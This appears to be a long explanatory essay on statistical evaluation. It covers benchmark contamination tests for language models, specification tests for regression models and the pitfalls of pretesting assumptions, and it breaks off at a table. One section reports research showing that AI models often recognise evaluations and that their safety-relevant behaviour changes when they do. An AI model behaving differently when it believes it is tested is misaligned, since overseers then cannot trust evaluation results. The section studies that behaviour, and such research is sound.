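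Low perplexity on a benchmark may mean that the model was trained on it, or only that the text is easy to predict. Oren, Meister and colleagues (2023), in *Proving Test Set Contamination in Black Box Language Models*, tested the order of the questions instead. If the questions are exchangeable, meaning that every order is equally likely, a model that was not trained on the benchmark should be no more likely to favor the published order than any other. The auditor joins the questions into one text and uses a permutation test to check whether the model gives the published order an unusually high log-probability compared with shuffled versions.

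This version needs a very large number of shuffles to produce strong evidence, so Oren and colleagues also cut the benchmark into 50 blocks, compared the published order with the average shuffled order within each block, and used a t-test to check whether the average difference was above zero.

To measure the test's power, they trained a 1.4-billion-parameter model on Wikipedia text in which they had planted ten test sets. The test detected all seven sets that appeared 10 or more times, with p-values below one in ten billion, and none of the three that appeared once. In another experiment, with one to seven copies, detection became reliable at around four. A single copy may do little harm, since it barely affected benchmark scores in earlier work they cite.

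They then audited four public models on eight benchmarks and found little evidence of contamination. The smallest p-value was 0.001, for Mistral-7B on a set of science questions. In about 30 tests, a p-value this small would occur by chance roughly 3% of the time, and they advise interpreting it cautiously. *MEGAVERSE* (2023), however, applied the same test to multilingual benchmarks and flagged every model it tested except the base version of Gemma.

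A rejection is evidence of contamination only if the questions are exchangeable. If neighbouring questions share a topic, any competent model may assign the published order a higher probability, even if it has never seen the benchmark. Oren and colleagues suspected that the questions were not exchangeable in at least 14 of the 57 parts of MMLU, a widely used collection of exam questions. They used a model trained only on biomedical papers as a control, since a rejection there would suggest that the benchmark's order, rather than contamination, was the cause. Gemma's base model passed the test in *MEGAVERSE*, which is likewise some evidence that the order alone does not cause rejections there. Benchmark makers can guarantee exchangeability by shuffling the questions before they publish them.

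The order test detects only word-for-word copies, and it needs log-probabilities. *Uncovering the Tells* (2026) proposes a test that needs only the tokens a model outputs. The auditor asks the model to continue a benchmark text at chosen positions, with and without extra context in front, and counts how often the context turns a wrong prediction into a right one or the reverse. Context can correct few predictions on a memorized text, because the model already gets most of them right.

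Another approach is to prepare the benchmark before releasing it. Its makers reword each question in several ways, publish one wording and keep the others private. A model that assigns higher probability to the published wordings has probably trained on them. This assumes that a model that hasn't trained on the benchmark would assign both the same probability on average. *Dataset Watermarking with Provable Black-Box Detection* (2026) checked that assumption for STAMP, an existing test of this kind, and found it false. On MMLU, STAMP flagged uncontaminated models up to 15.8% of the time, although its nominal false-alarm rate was 5%. The paper proposes a watermarked benchmark as a replacement.

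Contamination is even harder to detect in models that reason at length before answering. *On The Fragility of Benchmark Contamination Detection in Reasoning Models* (2025) evaluated ten detection methods and found that contamination in these models can leave little evidence for any of them to detect.

### What a clean audit is worth

Shihab, Akter and Sharma (2026), in *When Is Benchmark Contamination Detectable?*, calculate the power of a contamination audit. They assume that the model saw a fraction f of the benchmark's items in training, and that the auditor gives every item a score, such as its perplexity. Let e be the difference between the average scores of seen and unseen items, divided by the standard deviation of the unseen items' scores. At a 5% false-alarm rate, the audit needs roughly (2.49 / (f × e))² items for 80% power.

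If e is 0.5 and the model saw 5% of the items, the auditor needs about 9,900 items for 80% power. With a benchmark of 1,000 items, the audit has that power only if the model saw at least 16% of them, so it can miss a leak of 100 questions.

The formula relies on a Gaussian approximation, which was poor for small audits. Shihab and colleagues tested the formula on nine combinations of small open models and texts where they controlled which items each model had seen. It was supposed to give 80% power, but the actual power was between 1% and 74%. Simulating the actual test on control data worked better. It gave between 78.5% and 92% power in eight of the combinations and returned no recommended sample size in the ninth.

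They also tested which kinds of exposure can be detected. They added four copies of each of 200 reading-comprehension questions to the training data of a model with 160 million parameters. Exact copies shifted the scores by 1.01 standard deviations, paraphrases by 0.70 and copies with scrambled word order by 0.44. They could not distinguish a model trained on only the answers from one with no exposure, so an audit of this kind would not detect that exposure.

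Seen and unseen items can differ for reasons unrelated to training. In one experiment, the two groups came from different collections of text, and a classifier could tell them apart almost perfectly without using the model. A detector tested on such data may only be recognising the topic. *Quantifying the Effect of Test Set Contamination on Generative Evaluations* (2026) lists flawed evaluations among the obstacles to progress in this area. Shihab and colleagues cite a study of 25 models in which only 201 of 335 audit outcomes were correct.

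To know e, an auditor needs items that the model certainly saw and comparable items that it certainly did not. The model's developer may have both, but an outside auditor of a closed model usually has neither, and so can't say what a clean result rules out. A clean training set is also not enough if the system can search the web during the test, a route to contamination that *Quantifying the Effect of Test Set Contamination on Generative Evaluations* points out for tool-using agents.

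### Whether a model can tell a test from real use

Held-out error predicts error in use only if the system treats a test case as it would treat the same case in use. The hospital's classifier always meets this condition, since the same 20 numbers always produce the same answer. A language model's input includes not just the task but also the phrasing, the setting and the earlier conversation, some of which may reveal that the conversation is a test. The model could then behave differently.

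Statistically, this is a two-sample problem: whether anything distinguishes a sample of evaluation transcripts from a sample of transcripts from real use. Researchers often train a classifier for this. Here they use the language model itself, because the differences it can detect are the ones that could change its behaviour.

The usual measure is the AUROC, the probability that a randomly chosen evaluation transcript gets a higher "this is a test" score than a randomly chosen real one. It ranges from 0.5 for guessing to 1 for perfect separation. Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues (2026), in *EvalDetectBench*, credit Needham and colleagues (2025) with the first systematic measurement. Needham's group tested nine leading models on 1,000 transcripts from 61 sources and found AUROCs of up to 0.83 overall and 0.95 for transcripts in which the model acts as an agent. Li and colleagues tested 12 models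 on 746 newer transcripts and found AUROCs from 0.76 for Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Haiku 4.5 to 0.89 for Claude Opus 4.6. The newest model scored highest within each of the three commercial model families.

An AUROC of 0.89 implies that the distributions of transcripts from tests and real use are at least 0.53 apart in total variation distance. A behaviour could therefore be 53 percentage points more common in real use than in tests, but the data don't show that any such difference exists.

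Part of the difference between the evaluation transcripts and the real ones is unrelated to testing itself. In Li and colleagues' collection, the evaluation transcripts are mostly short questions and answers, while the real ones include a larger share of coding sessions, so a model can gain some of its score by recognising the format. Scores also depend on which model took part in the conversation. When six models judged real conversations involving one another, all of them rated those involving Claude Opus 4.5 as the most like real use. Which model was in the conversation explained 11.25% of the variation in scores, when ideally it would explain none.

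The raw rate at which a model calls evaluations "tests" can also mislead. In the same experiment, real conversations scored about 0.5 on average on a scale from 0 to 1, so the models had a high false-alarm rate. The wording of the question also affects the rate. On two benchmarks built from realistic work tasks, GPT-5.4 almost never labelled a transcript a test when asked about the motive behind the request, but usually did when asked where the interaction came from. Li and colleagues therefore choose the questions separately for each model. Using one fixed set can understate a model's AUROC by up to 0.08.

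Asking a model directly whether it is being tested shows what it can recognise, which may be more than it notices unprompted. Li and colleagues treat the result as an upper limit, provided that the model answers honestly, which nobody has tested. Counting how often a model mentions unprompted that it may be in a test gives a lower limit. Apollo Research reports seeing this in up to a third of the runs in one set of tests of Claude 3.7 Sonnet, and Anthropic's system card for Claude Sonnet 4.5 (2025) reports a rise from 20% to 80% during training. Models that don't write out their reasoning mention it less than 1% of the time, but this is weak evidence that they don't recognise tests.

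Evidence also suggests that recognising a test affects how a model behaves. Li and colleagues cite several experiments, including some in Anthropic's 2026 system card for Claude Opus 4.7, in which safety-relevant behaviour changed when researchers altered the internal signals associated with recognising a test. For these models, a failure rate measured in a recognisable test may not match the rate in real use.

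One response is to build evaluations from real conversations. Williams and colleagues at OpenAI (2025) proposed deleting the assistant's last reply from a real conversation and having the new model write its own. The user's messages are authentic, but the assistant's earlier replies still come from another model. Li and colleagues tested whether replacing more of the conversation removes the older model's traces. They regenerated up to the last nine messages, and the identity of the original model still explained between 8.4% and 11.3% of the variation in scores, with no steady decline as more messages were regenerated.

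One recommendation is to compare a model's evaluations with real conversations from its own family, or from a family whose transcripts get similar scores. An unreleased model has no real conversations, so its developer has to use a predecessor's. Outsiders have to rely on conversations that users have chosen to make public, which probably differ from any provider's traffic.

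## Specification tests for a fitted statistical model

The error rate on held-out cases may be high because the labels are noisy, the hypothesis class contains no good rule, or the learner missed a good rule in the class. Statisticians use specification tests mainly to check for a wrong class. The analyst works out something that must be true of the data if the fitted model is right, then measures how far the data depart from it.

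Suppose the hospital also uses linear regression to predict how many days each patient will stay. A patient's residual is the actual stay minus the predicted one. If the true average stay is a weighted sum of the 20 measurements plus a constant, then the residuals average zero among patients with any given set of measurements. They also average zero after the analysts multiply each one by any function of the patient's measurements, such as the square of one reading. Least squares, the usual fitting method, makes the average zero when the multiplier is a constant or one of the 20 measurements, even if the model is wrong. A test therefore has to use another function or another consequence of the model.

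### Repeated measurements at the same input

The lack-of-fit F test compares cases whose inputs are identical. Penn State's *Decomposing The Error When There Are Replicates* uses an invented example with 11 records, each giving the minimum deposit a bank requires for a new account (one of six sizes) and the number of accounts opened. The two records at $75 show 28 and 42 new accounts, an average of 35, while the fitted line predicts 87.5. Each record is 7 away from that average, which can only be noise because the deposit is the same. The average is 52.5 away from the line, much more than noise of that size would explain.

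Over all 11 records, the squared distances from the group averages add up to 1,148, and the squared distances between the group averages and the line add up to 13,594. The test divides each sum by its degrees of freedom, which are 5 for the noise (11 records minus 6 averages) and 4 for the lack of fit (6 averages minus the line's slope and intercept). The results are 230 and 3,398, and the F statistic is the second divided by the first, 14.8. Under the null hypothesis that the true averages lie on a line, both results estimate the noise variance, so the ratio should be close to 1. Penn State's *The Lack of Fit F-test When There Are Replicates* gives a p-value of 0.006, so a straight line is the wrong class here.

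The p-value relies on independent, normally distributed noise with the same variance at every input. The test also can't detect a missing input. If the length of stay depends on a diagnosis that nobody recorded, patients with identical measurements differ more from one another, and the test counts the difference as noise.

With yes/no labels, repeated inputs also give a limit on how accurate any classifier can be. Suppose that in 30% of pairs of patients with identical inputs, the two patients have opposite labels. A classifier gives both patients the same answer, so it is wrong about one patient in each of those pairs, and its error rate across all the pairs is at least 15%. This is a lower bound on opt for every hypothesis class that uses the same inputs, and held-out error alone couldn't provide it.

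Repeats are hard to find. With 20 continuous measurements, no two patients match, so the test can't run. The analysts could create matches by rounding each reading into coarse bands, but real differences between patients in the same bands would then count as noise.

### Ramsey's RESET

Without repeated inputs, the analysts can look for curvature instead. Ramsey (1969), in *Tests for Specification Errors in Classical Linear Least-Squares Regression Analysis*, proposed four procedures, the best known being RESET (regression equation specification error test). The analysts fit the regression, add the squares (and often the cubes) of its predictions as extra inputs, and fit it again. They then use an F test to check whether the added inputs improve the fit by more than chance would. The null hypothesis is that the true coefficients of the added inputs are zero.

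Using the predictions greatly reduces the data needed. Twenty measurements have 210 squares and pairwise products, and the squared prediction combines them all into one extra input. But the proportions are fixed, so RESET can miss curvature that the predictions don't reflect. Suppose stays rise steadily with one reading and are also longer when a second, independent Gaussian reading is either very low or very high. Stays have no linear trend in the second reading, so the predictions barely depend on it and RESET misses the curvature.

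Ramsey meant his procedures to detect omitted variables as well as a wrong functional form. Wooldridge (2011) argues in *Interpretation RESET-Test* that RESET tests only functional form. Suppose stays depend linearly on blood pressure and on smoking, which the hospital doesn't record, and that average smoking changes linearly with blood pressure. The average stay is then a linear function of blood pressure alone, so RESET rejects no more often than its false-alarm rate. *RESET* (2022) illustrates this with 1,000 simulated observations of wages and education. The regression left out a variable that affected wages, and RESET gave a p-value of 0.94.

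Whether the omission matters depends on how the hospital uses the model. The regression is sound for predicting stays, provided that smoking and blood pressure remain related in the same way after deployment. But the blood pressure coefficient includes part of the effect of smoking, so it is a wrong estimate of the effect of lowering a patient's blood pressure.

A model that passes RESET can also start to fail it when analysts improve the model. In another of Wooldridge's examples, the outcome depends on the square of a variable that is independent of the other input. RESET has nothing to detect while analysts leave this variable out, but it should reject the model once they add the variable as a linear term.

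### White's information matrix test

The tests so far concern average outcomes, but White's information matrix test (1982) applies to models that specify the whole probability distribution of the data. Analysts usually fit such a model by maximum likelihood, choosing the parameters that make the recorded data most probable. They can then calculate the precision of the estimates from either of two quantities, A or B. A is the average curvature of the log-probability around the best parameters, with its sign reversed. B is the average squared slope of each record's log-probability. If the model is right, A and B are equal.

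Suppose the analysts assume that the number of emergency visits per patient follows a Poisson distribution, a standard one-parameter model for counts. A is then 1 divided by the mean, and B is the variance divided by the squared mean. If patients average 2 visits with a variance of 6, A is 0.5 and B is 1.5, which is evidence against the model. But A and B are equal whenever the variance equals the mean, which is also true of some distributions that are not Poisson. If a third of the patients made no visits and the rest made exactly three, the mean and variance would both be 2, and there would be no difference between A and B for the test to detect.

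With k parameters, A and B are symmetric matrices, and the null hypothesis is that all k(k + 1)/2 distinct entries of A − B are zero. For a model with 20 weights, that is 210 conditions to test at once. Golden, Henley and colleagues (2016), in *Generalized Information Matrix Tests for Detecting Model Misspecification*, report that for many years few analysts used the test outside linear regression because it was unstable, possibly due to its many degrees of freedom. They develop versions that compare summaries of A and B instead of every entry. In their simulations of logistic regression, the versions with fewer degrees of freedom performed better. Rejecting one of these narrower hypotheses still implies that the model is wrong, but passing a narrower test covers less than passing the full test.

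In logistic regression, which predicts the probability p of a yes label, A and B differ only through errors in the predicted probabilities, and each error has weight 1 − 2p. This weight is zero where the model predicts 50%, so the test is least sensitive to errors near the boundary where the classifier's decision changes.

### The Sargan-Hansen test of surplus restrictions

Sometimes the hospital wants to know the effect of changing an input, such as how many days of readmission each follow-up visit prevents. This requires more than accurate prediction. Sicker patients get more visits and also more readmissions, so a simple regression understates the effect of the visits. Economists deal with this by using an instrument, a variable that affects the number of visits but has no other connection to readmission. Possible instruments here are a reminder letter and the patient's distance from the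 clinic.

One instrument is enough to estimate one effect, but requiring it to be unrelated to the residual determines the estimate and leaves nothing to test. A second instrument adds a surplus condition, which can be tested. The Sargan-Hansen test averages the product of each instrument and the residual, then combines the averages into one statistic, J. If all the instruments are valid and the model is linear, J approximately follows a chi-squared distribution with as many degrees of freedom as there are surplus conditions. With two instruments for one effect, the test checks whether both give the same estimate.

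Both instruments can lead to the same wrong estimate. In large samples, an instrument's bias is its covariance with the unmeasured causes of readmission divided by its covariance with the number of visits. Kiviet and Kripfganz (2021), in *Instrument approval by the Sargan test and its consequences for coefficient estimation*, prove for a simple model that the Sargan test has no power when this ratio is the same for both instruments, however large the bias is, so more data don't help.

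Kiviet and Kripfganz also simulated less extreme cases with 250 observations. When one instrument was valid and the other correlated at 0.1 with the unmeasured causes, the test detected the problem at most 30% of the time at the 5% level, and the estimate based on both instruments was substantially biased. Because analysts treat a pass as approval of their instruments, they suggest requiring a p-value above 0.5, or even higher. Parente and Santos Silva (2012), in *A cautionary note on tests of overidentifying restrictions*, go further and argue that the test gives little information about whether the conditions behind the estimate are valid.

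### Hausman's comparison of two estimates

*Specification Tests in Econometrics* (Hausman, working paper 1976, final version 1978) compares two estimates of the same quantity. One is efficient (it has the smallest possible variance) if the model is right, but biased if the model is wrong. The other has a larger variance but remains unbiased under the violation being tested for. Under the null hypothesis that the model is right, the two estimates differ only by chance.

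Suppose ordinary regression gives an estimated reduction of 1.20 readmission days per follow-up visit, with a standard error of 0.10, and an instrumental-variable estimate is 1.50 days, with a standard error of 0.18. The difference is 0.30, and the analysts need its variance. The two estimates are correlated because they come from the same patients, but Hausman shows that the variance of the difference is the variance of the robust instrumental-variable estimate minus that of the efficient regression estimate. This is because an efficient estimate must be uncorrelated with the difference. If it were correlated, adding a small multiple of the difference would give an estimate with a lower variance, so the original estimate would not be efficient.

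The statistic is therefore 0.30² / (0.18² − 0.10²) = 0.09 / 0.0224 = 4.02. Its p-value under a chi-squared distribution with one degree of freedom is about 0.045, so a test at the 5% level rejects the ordinary regression. If the analysts had wrongly treated the two estimates as independent and added the variances, the p-value would have been about 0.15.

The robust estimate is valid only if its instrument, distance from the clinic, is unrelated to the unmeasured causes of readmission. If distance reflects how healthy a neighbourhood is, the estimate of 1.50 is biased. The test could then reject a sound regression, or accept an unsound one because both estimates are wrong by the same amount. With only one instrument, the Sargan-Hansen test can't check whether the instrument meets this condition.

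Subtracting the variances is correct only if the first estimate is efficient. *The Hausman Test, and Some Alternatives, with Heteroskedastic Data* (2012) points out that least squares loses its efficiency when the noise is larger for some cases than for others. Analysts then have to estimate the variance of the difference directly.

Hausman also recommends checking the test's power after a pass. The standard error of the difference is 0.15 here, so the test would detect a true bias of 0.30 days about half the time and a bias of 0.15 days about 17% of the time. A pass would have been weak evidence that the ordinary regression was sound. *A Misuse of Specification Tests* (2022) makes the more basic objection that a correct model is neither necessary nor sufficient for an estimate to be unbiased in large samples. An analyst who mainly cares about the estimate therefore can't conclude from the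 test result whether the estimate is biased.

### Tests against every departure

RESET and the Sargan-Hansen test target particular departures. Bierens (1982) found a way to test for every departure in the average outcome at once. *Specification tests for regression models with measurement errors* (2025) describes the method. Residuals average zero at every input exactly when they average zero after being multiplied by the sine and cosine of a weighted sum of the input variables, for every choice of weights. Bierens's statistic squares these averages and adds them up over all the choices of weights.

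*A Powerful Chi-Square Specification Test with Support Vectors* (2025) describes a later extension that uses kernels, functions that measure how similar two inputs are. The kernel statistic multiplies the residuals of each pair of patients, weights the product by the patients' similarity, and adds up the results. The total is large if similar patients tend to have errors in the same direction.

The power of these tests against any fixed departure approaches 100% as the sample grows. Freedman's limit on diagnostics still applies, because the sample size needed to detect a departure depends on the departure and can be arbitrarily large. The null hypothesis concerns only the average outcome at each input. As *Model Checking for Regressions Based on Weighted Residual Processes* (2026) notes, it leaves the distribution of the noise unrestricted, so a pass doesn't justify standard errors that assume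 equal variances.

Analysts can use the kernel Stein discrepancy to test a whole distribution. If a reading x is standard Gaussian, the average slope of any smooth function f at x equals the average of x·f(x), as long as f doesn't grow too fast. For f(x) = x, this means x² must average 1, and for f(x) = x³, x⁴ must average three times as much as x². The discrepancy is the largest violation of this equality over a rich set of functions. Similar identities exist for other distributions with a smooth density.

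The calculation needs only the slope of the log-density, which does not depend on the density's constant factor. *A Kernelized Stein Discrepancy for Goodness-of-fit Tests and Model Evaluation* (2016) therefore recommends it for complex models in which that factor is too hard to compute. The standard statistic compares every pair of records, or about 50 million pairs for the hospital. *A Linear-Time Kernel Goodness-of-Fit Test* (2017) reports that a simple version whose running time is proportional to m has much less power, and proposes a different fast statistic.

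A test that covers more kinds of departure from the model has less power against each one. Suppose the hospital's regression omits one important product of two measurements, and the analysts have enough records to detect this 80% of the time by testing that product alone at the 5% level. If they instead use a chi-squared test of all 210 squares and products together at the same level, their power falls to about 10%, and they would need roughly seven times as many records to get back to 80%. But if they test only one product and the problem lies in an unrelated one, their power is 5% however many records they have.

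A Bierens-style test covers infinitely many departures from the model, but it can't weight them all equally. It usually gives most of the weight to smooth departures, so it needs very large samples to detect rapid fluctuations.

### Learning where to look

Recent tests use machine learning to choose which departure from the model to test for. Scheidegger, Londschien and Bühlmann (2025), in *Machine-Learning-Powered Specification Testing in Linear Instrumental Variable Models*, split the records into two parts. On the first part, they fit the linear model and train a learner, such as a random forest, to predict its residuals from the instruments (or from the inputs, in an ordinary regression). On the second part, they refit the model, multiply each residual by the learner's prediction for that case, and add up the products. They divide the total by its standard error and compare the result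 with a normal distribution. A large positive value means the learner found a pattern the linear model missed.

If the linear model is right, the residuals contain no pattern and the learner fits only noise. Its predictions are then arbitrary, but they don't depend on the second part of the data, so the false-alarm rate still approaches 5% in large samples, even with a poor learner. The test's power does depend on the learner, so a pass means that this learner found no strong pattern with the records it had.

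Unlike the Sargan-Hansen test, this test can work with one instrument per effect, but it requires the stronger assumption that the unmeasured causes average zero at every value of the instrument. Some wrong models still pass. If the only instrument is whether the patient received a reminder letter, the analysts can always find an intercept and a slope that make the residuals average zero both with and without the letter, so no test based on this assumption can detect that the model is wrong.

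Machine learning creates a separate problem when it supplies part of the model being tested. Suppose the hospital wants to test whether follow-up helps all patients equally. The analysts must first estimate who tends to receive follow-up and how patients would fare with and without it. If they use flexible learners for this, the learners' errors can lead the test to falsely reject the assumption of equal benefit.

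*Locally Robust Kernel Specification Tests for Conditional Moment Restrictions* (2026) deals with this in two ways. It constructs the test statistic so that small errors in the learned parts cancel to a first approximation. It also uses cross-fitting, which trains the learners on one part of the records, tests on another, and then swaps the parts. *Orthogonal Integrated Conditional Moment Tests for Treatment Effect Heterogeneity* (2026) develops a related test of whether the treatment's benefit is the same for everyone or follows a form chosen in advance, such as a straight line in age.

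### Whether the class contains a good rule

All of these tests check whether a model is exactly right, which is more than a learning guarantee requires. To decide whether linear rules are good enough, the hospital needs to know how much accuracy it loses by using them.

The usual way to find out is to train a more flexible learner, such as a large collection of decision trees, and compare it with the linear classifier on fresh cases. If, out of 10,000 cases, only the linear classifier is wrong on 900 and only the flexible one is wrong on 600, the flexible classifier's error rate is 3 percentage points lower, with a 95% margin of error of about 0.8 points. Cases that both classifiers get right or both get wrong don't affect the difference.

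This comparison is informative mainly when the flexible learner does better, because that proves that some rule outside the linear class is better than the one the linear learner found. The linear learner may still have missed a linear rule that does just as well. If the flexible learner doesn't do better, the labels may be too noisy for any rule to do so, or the flexible learner may have needed more data.

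Squared error is more useful to the analysts because least squares finds the best linear fit quickly. They code the follow-up labels as +1 and −1 and find the weighted sum of measurements with the smallest average squared distance, v, from the labels. If they classify each patient by the sign of this sum, every mistake contributes a squared distance of at least 1, so the error rate is at most v. If v is 0.2, the class therefore contains a rule with an error rate of 20% or less, whatever the distribution of the inputs.

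A large v is harder to interpret. If the inputs are standard Gaussian, v is 0.36 even when some linear rule is perfect, because a weighted sum can't match labels that jump from −1 to +1. If v is 1, the best fit explains nothing, so any linear rule's mistakes must cancel the linear trend that the rule would otherwise produce. Mistakes on patients far from the boundary cancel the most, but even if all the mistakes were there, a linear rule of the hospital's kind would have to err on at least 24% of patients under a Gaussian distribution. Without an assumption about the inputs, this argument fails, because mistakes on a few extreme patients could cancel the trend.

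### Estimating the best fit before anyone can learn it

Least squares needs more records than features, because otherwise it can usually match every label exactly, even if the labels are pure noise. Kong and Valiant (2018), in *Estimating Learnability in the Sublinear Data Regime*, show that analysts can estimate v even with fewer records than features, without finding the rule that achieves it. One use they propose is deciding which data to collect. The hospital, for example, could test a panel of 20,000 genetic markers on 5,000 patients before paying to use it more widely.

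For each pair of patients, the analysts multiply the two patients' values for each marker, add up these products, and multiply the sum by both patients' labels. They then average the results over all pairs. If the markers are uncorrelated and have mean zero and variance one, this average estimates the share of the variance in the labels that the best linear fit explains. Multiplying one patient's markers by the label gives an unbiased but very noisy estimate of the best weights. Each pair combines two independent estimates of this kind into an unbiased estimate of the sum of the squared weights, which equals the explained share. Much of the noise cancels in the total, although the individual weights remain unknown.

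If the labels are unrelated to the markers and evenly split, the standard deviation of the estimate is √(2d)/m, which is 0.04 for the pilot. An estimate of 0.7 would therefore be clear evidence of a signal. It would put v at about 0.3, so a linear rule with an error rate of about 30% or less should exist, although 5,000 patients are too few to find the best weights. In general, the method needs on the order of √d samples, while learning the weights takes on the order of d.

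The labels can depend on the markers in any way, but the inputs have to meet two conditions. Their fourth moments must be bounded, which rules out very heavy tails, and the analysts must know how the markers are correlated so that they can rescale the data. Without rescaling, a signal could be hidden in combinations of markers that hardly vary between patients. Kong and Valiant prove that if the correlations and the size of the weights are unrestricted, no method can reliably tell noiseless labels from pure noise with fewer than on the order of d samples.

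If the correlations are unknown but no direction has too large a variance, the sample size grows roughly as d^(1 − √ε) when the labels are a linear function plus independent noise. For ε = 0.01 that is d^0.9, or about 7,400 patients ignoring constant factors, so the reduction in sample size is much smaller. Analysts can also estimate the correlations from unlabelled records. For well-behaved inputs this takes on the order of d/ε² records, or two million for ε = 0.1, so the approach is more practical for text or images than for an expensive genetic panel.

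Estimating the error rate of the best linear classifier takes stronger assumptions than estimating v. Kong and Valiant require Gaussian inputs, labels that follow a logistic model, and equally common classes. Some assumptions of this kind are unavoidable because, for arbitrary data, estimating the best linear classifier's error rate is NP-hard, as is finding a good linear classifier. Their method still worked well on several real datasets that were unlikely to satisfy the assumptions exactly.

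## Drawing conclusions after an assumption has passed a test

Analysts usually test an assumption to decide whether they can rely on it. *AgroDesign* (2026), a Python framework for analysing agricultural experiments, automates the common rule for deciding this. It tests whether a fitted model's residuals are normal, with equal variances across treatments, and treats the conclusions as statistically valid if the tests don't reject these assumptions. A guarantee holds when its assumption is true, but under this rule analysts also rely on the guarantee when a false assumption passes the test.

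Suppose the assumption is false in half of all cases, and the test has a 5% false-alarm rate and 30% power. Out of 1,000 cases, 475 of the 500 where the assumption is true pass the test, and so do 350 of the 500 where it is false. The assumption is therefore false in 42% of the cases that pass (350 of 825), compared with 50% before the test.

Accepting more false alarms partly fixes this. Shamsudheen and Hennig review research on combined procedures, which test an assumption and then choose the main method according to the result. Some of that research recommends running the preliminary test at a level of 15% or 20%. If the test statistic is normally distributed, raising the false-alarm rate from 5% to 20% in this example raises the power from 30% to 56%. The share of violations among the passes falls to 35%, but the analysts reject one sound case in five.

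### How selecting on a pass distorts later estimates

Even when an assumption is true, data that pass a test of it don't exactly follow the assumed distribution. If a test rejects whenever more than 36 of 10,000 readings lie beyond three standard deviations, some Gaussian samples fail, and those that pass have slightly thinner tails than a Gaussian on average. This rarely matters, but selecting data this way does more harm when the assumption is false and the same noise affects both the test and the later estimate.

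Suppose the hospital introduces follow-up visits in its east wing but not its west wing. To estimate their effect on readmission days per patient, it compares how much that figure changed in each wing from the year before the visits to the year after. This method, called difference-in-differences, assumes parallel trends, meaning that the figure would have changed by the same amount in both wings without the visits. Nobody can observe how the east wing's figure would have changed without them, so analysts test whether the two wings' figures changed by the same amount in the year before the visits started.

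Suppose the visits have no effect, but readmissions in the east wing rise by 0.20 days a year relative to the west wing for some other reason. If each comparison has a standard error of 0.10, a 5% test detects the trend about half the time. The estimated effect of the visits is 0.20 days too high on average over all possible datasets. The average error rises to 0.24 days among datasets that pass the test, if the noise is independent across years and equally large in each.

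The extra bias arises because both comparisons use the year just before the visits. The test tends to miss the trend when readmissions in the east wing happened to be low that year, because a low figure hides the earlier rise and exaggerates the later one. A 95% confidence interval excludes the true effect of zero in 52% of all datasets, and in 69% of those that pass the test.

Roth (2022), in *Pretest with Caution*, measured how much this could matter in published economics. He found 70 papers with the relevant kind of plot in three leading journals and had suitable data for 12. None of the 12 discussed how large an earlier trend its data could rule out. For each, he used the paper's own number of periods and estimated noise to find the linear trend that the usual test would miss half the time. With that trend present, 95% intervals for the average effect missed the true value 9% to 76%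 of the time, depending on the paper, and 9% to 87% of the time among datasets that passed the test. Selecting on a pass raised the miss rate for nine papers and lowered it for two.

These figures apply only to linear trends. Published papers may also have weaker tests than average, because a significant earlier trend makes a paper harder to publish. Roth shows that when trends are parallel, the estimate remains unbiased after the data pass a two-sided test, and the intervals tend to be slightly too wide.

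Testing can therefore still reduce bias on average. Suppose half of all hospitals that try such visits have the 0.20-day trend and the other half have none. If all of them report an estimate, the average bias is 0.10 days. If only the hospitals that pass the test report one, 34% of the reports come from hospitals with the trend, and the average bias is 0.08 days.

### Choosing a method with a weak test

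Many analysts use the Hausman test to choose between a regression estimate and an instrumental-variable estimate. In the earlier example, the Hausman test would miss a bias of 0.30 days in the regression estimate about 48% of the time. That bias is three times the regression estimate's standard error, so a 5% test based on the regression rejects the true effect about 85% of the time. An analyst who chooses an estimate with the Hausman test and then uses it to test the effect will therefore reject the true effect at least 41% of the time.

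In this example, low power causes the harm and selection does not contribute, because the regression estimate is uncorrelated with the difference that the Hausman test measures.

Guggenberger (2010), in *The Impact of a Hausman Pretest on the Asymptotic Size*, proved that in large samples the worst-case false-alarm rate of this procedure is 100% for empirically relevant parameter ranges. More records make the regression more precise, so a smaller bias is enough to cause a false alarm, and the Hausman test can miss a bias that small. Slides for a talk on the result, *The impact of a Hausman pretest on the size*, include a simulation with 1,000 records and one instrument. The Hausman test rejected 21% of the time, and the two-stage test rejected the true value 79% of the time at a nominal 5% level. Guggenberger recommends using the instrumental-variable estimate from the start, or a test designed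 for weak instruments if the instruments may be weak.

Model selection raises the same problem. Analysts who drop a measurement because its coefficient is not significant have tested whether the coefficient is zero and then treated it as zero. Some selection rules are consistent, meaning their probability of choosing the right model approaches 100% as the sample grows. Leeb and Pötscher (2005), in *Model Selection and Inference*, call it a myth that using such a rule has no effect on later inference in large samples.

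Hodges' estimator shows why. One version takes the average of m records and replaces it with zero if it is within m^(−1/4) of zero. With 10,000 records of a standardised measurement, the cutoff is 0.1 and the standard error is 0.01. If the true average is 0.05, the estimator almost always returns zero, and an interval of 0 ± 0.02 misses the truth. With a million records, the cutoff falls to 0.032. The estimator then almost never returns zero when the true average is 0.05, but it almost always does when the true average is 0.016, which is 16 standard errors from zero. *Confidence Sets Based on Sparse Estimators Are Necessarily Large* (2007) notes that the worst-case coverage of such intervals tends to zero as the sample grows.

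It may also be impossible to tell from the data how large the distortion is. Leeb and Pötscher discuss an impossibility result about estimating the distribution of an estimator after model selection.

### Testing first or using a robust method

Critics of preliminary testing would rather start with a method that needs fewer assumptions. Hennig cites Fay and Proschan, who advise against using a normality test to choose between the t-test and a rank test, which uses only the order of the values. They argue that normality tests tend to have little power against the distributions that harm the t-test most.

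*Methodology in Practice* (Mayo and Spanos, 2004) argues for testing assumptions, observing that disputes over statistical results often depend on whether the assumptions were met. A 5% false-alarm rate is calculated from the model, so it applies to the data only if the model is adequate. Mayo holds that evidence supports a claim, including a model assumption, only if the claim has survived a test it would probably have failed if it were false. Using robust methods does not remove the need to check. *Statistical Model Validation* (Spanos, 2023) includes nonparametric and Bayesian methods among those that a wrong model makes unreliable. A rank test, for example, still assumes that the records are independent.

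Spanos also argues that selection is harmless because the preliminary test and the main test address different questions. This is correct for a t-test on normal data, where the standardised residuals are independent of the estimated mean and standard deviation, so a normality test based on them leaves the later false-alarm rate at 5%. But the argument fails when the data are not normal, which is when analysts need protection. Shamsudheen and Hennig describe simulations by Schucany and Ng in which the t-test's false-alarm rate was further from 5% on non-normal data that had passed a normality test than on unscreened data. They also know of no results on how severely assumption tests probe for the violations that matter.

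Their own simulation compares groups of 20 and 30 people whose true means differ by 1. The combined procedure tests normality at the 5% level, then uses the t-test if the data pass and the rank test if they fail.

| Distribution of the data | Power of the t-test | Power of the rank test | Power of the combined procedure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Normal | 92.2% | 90.8% | 92.2% |
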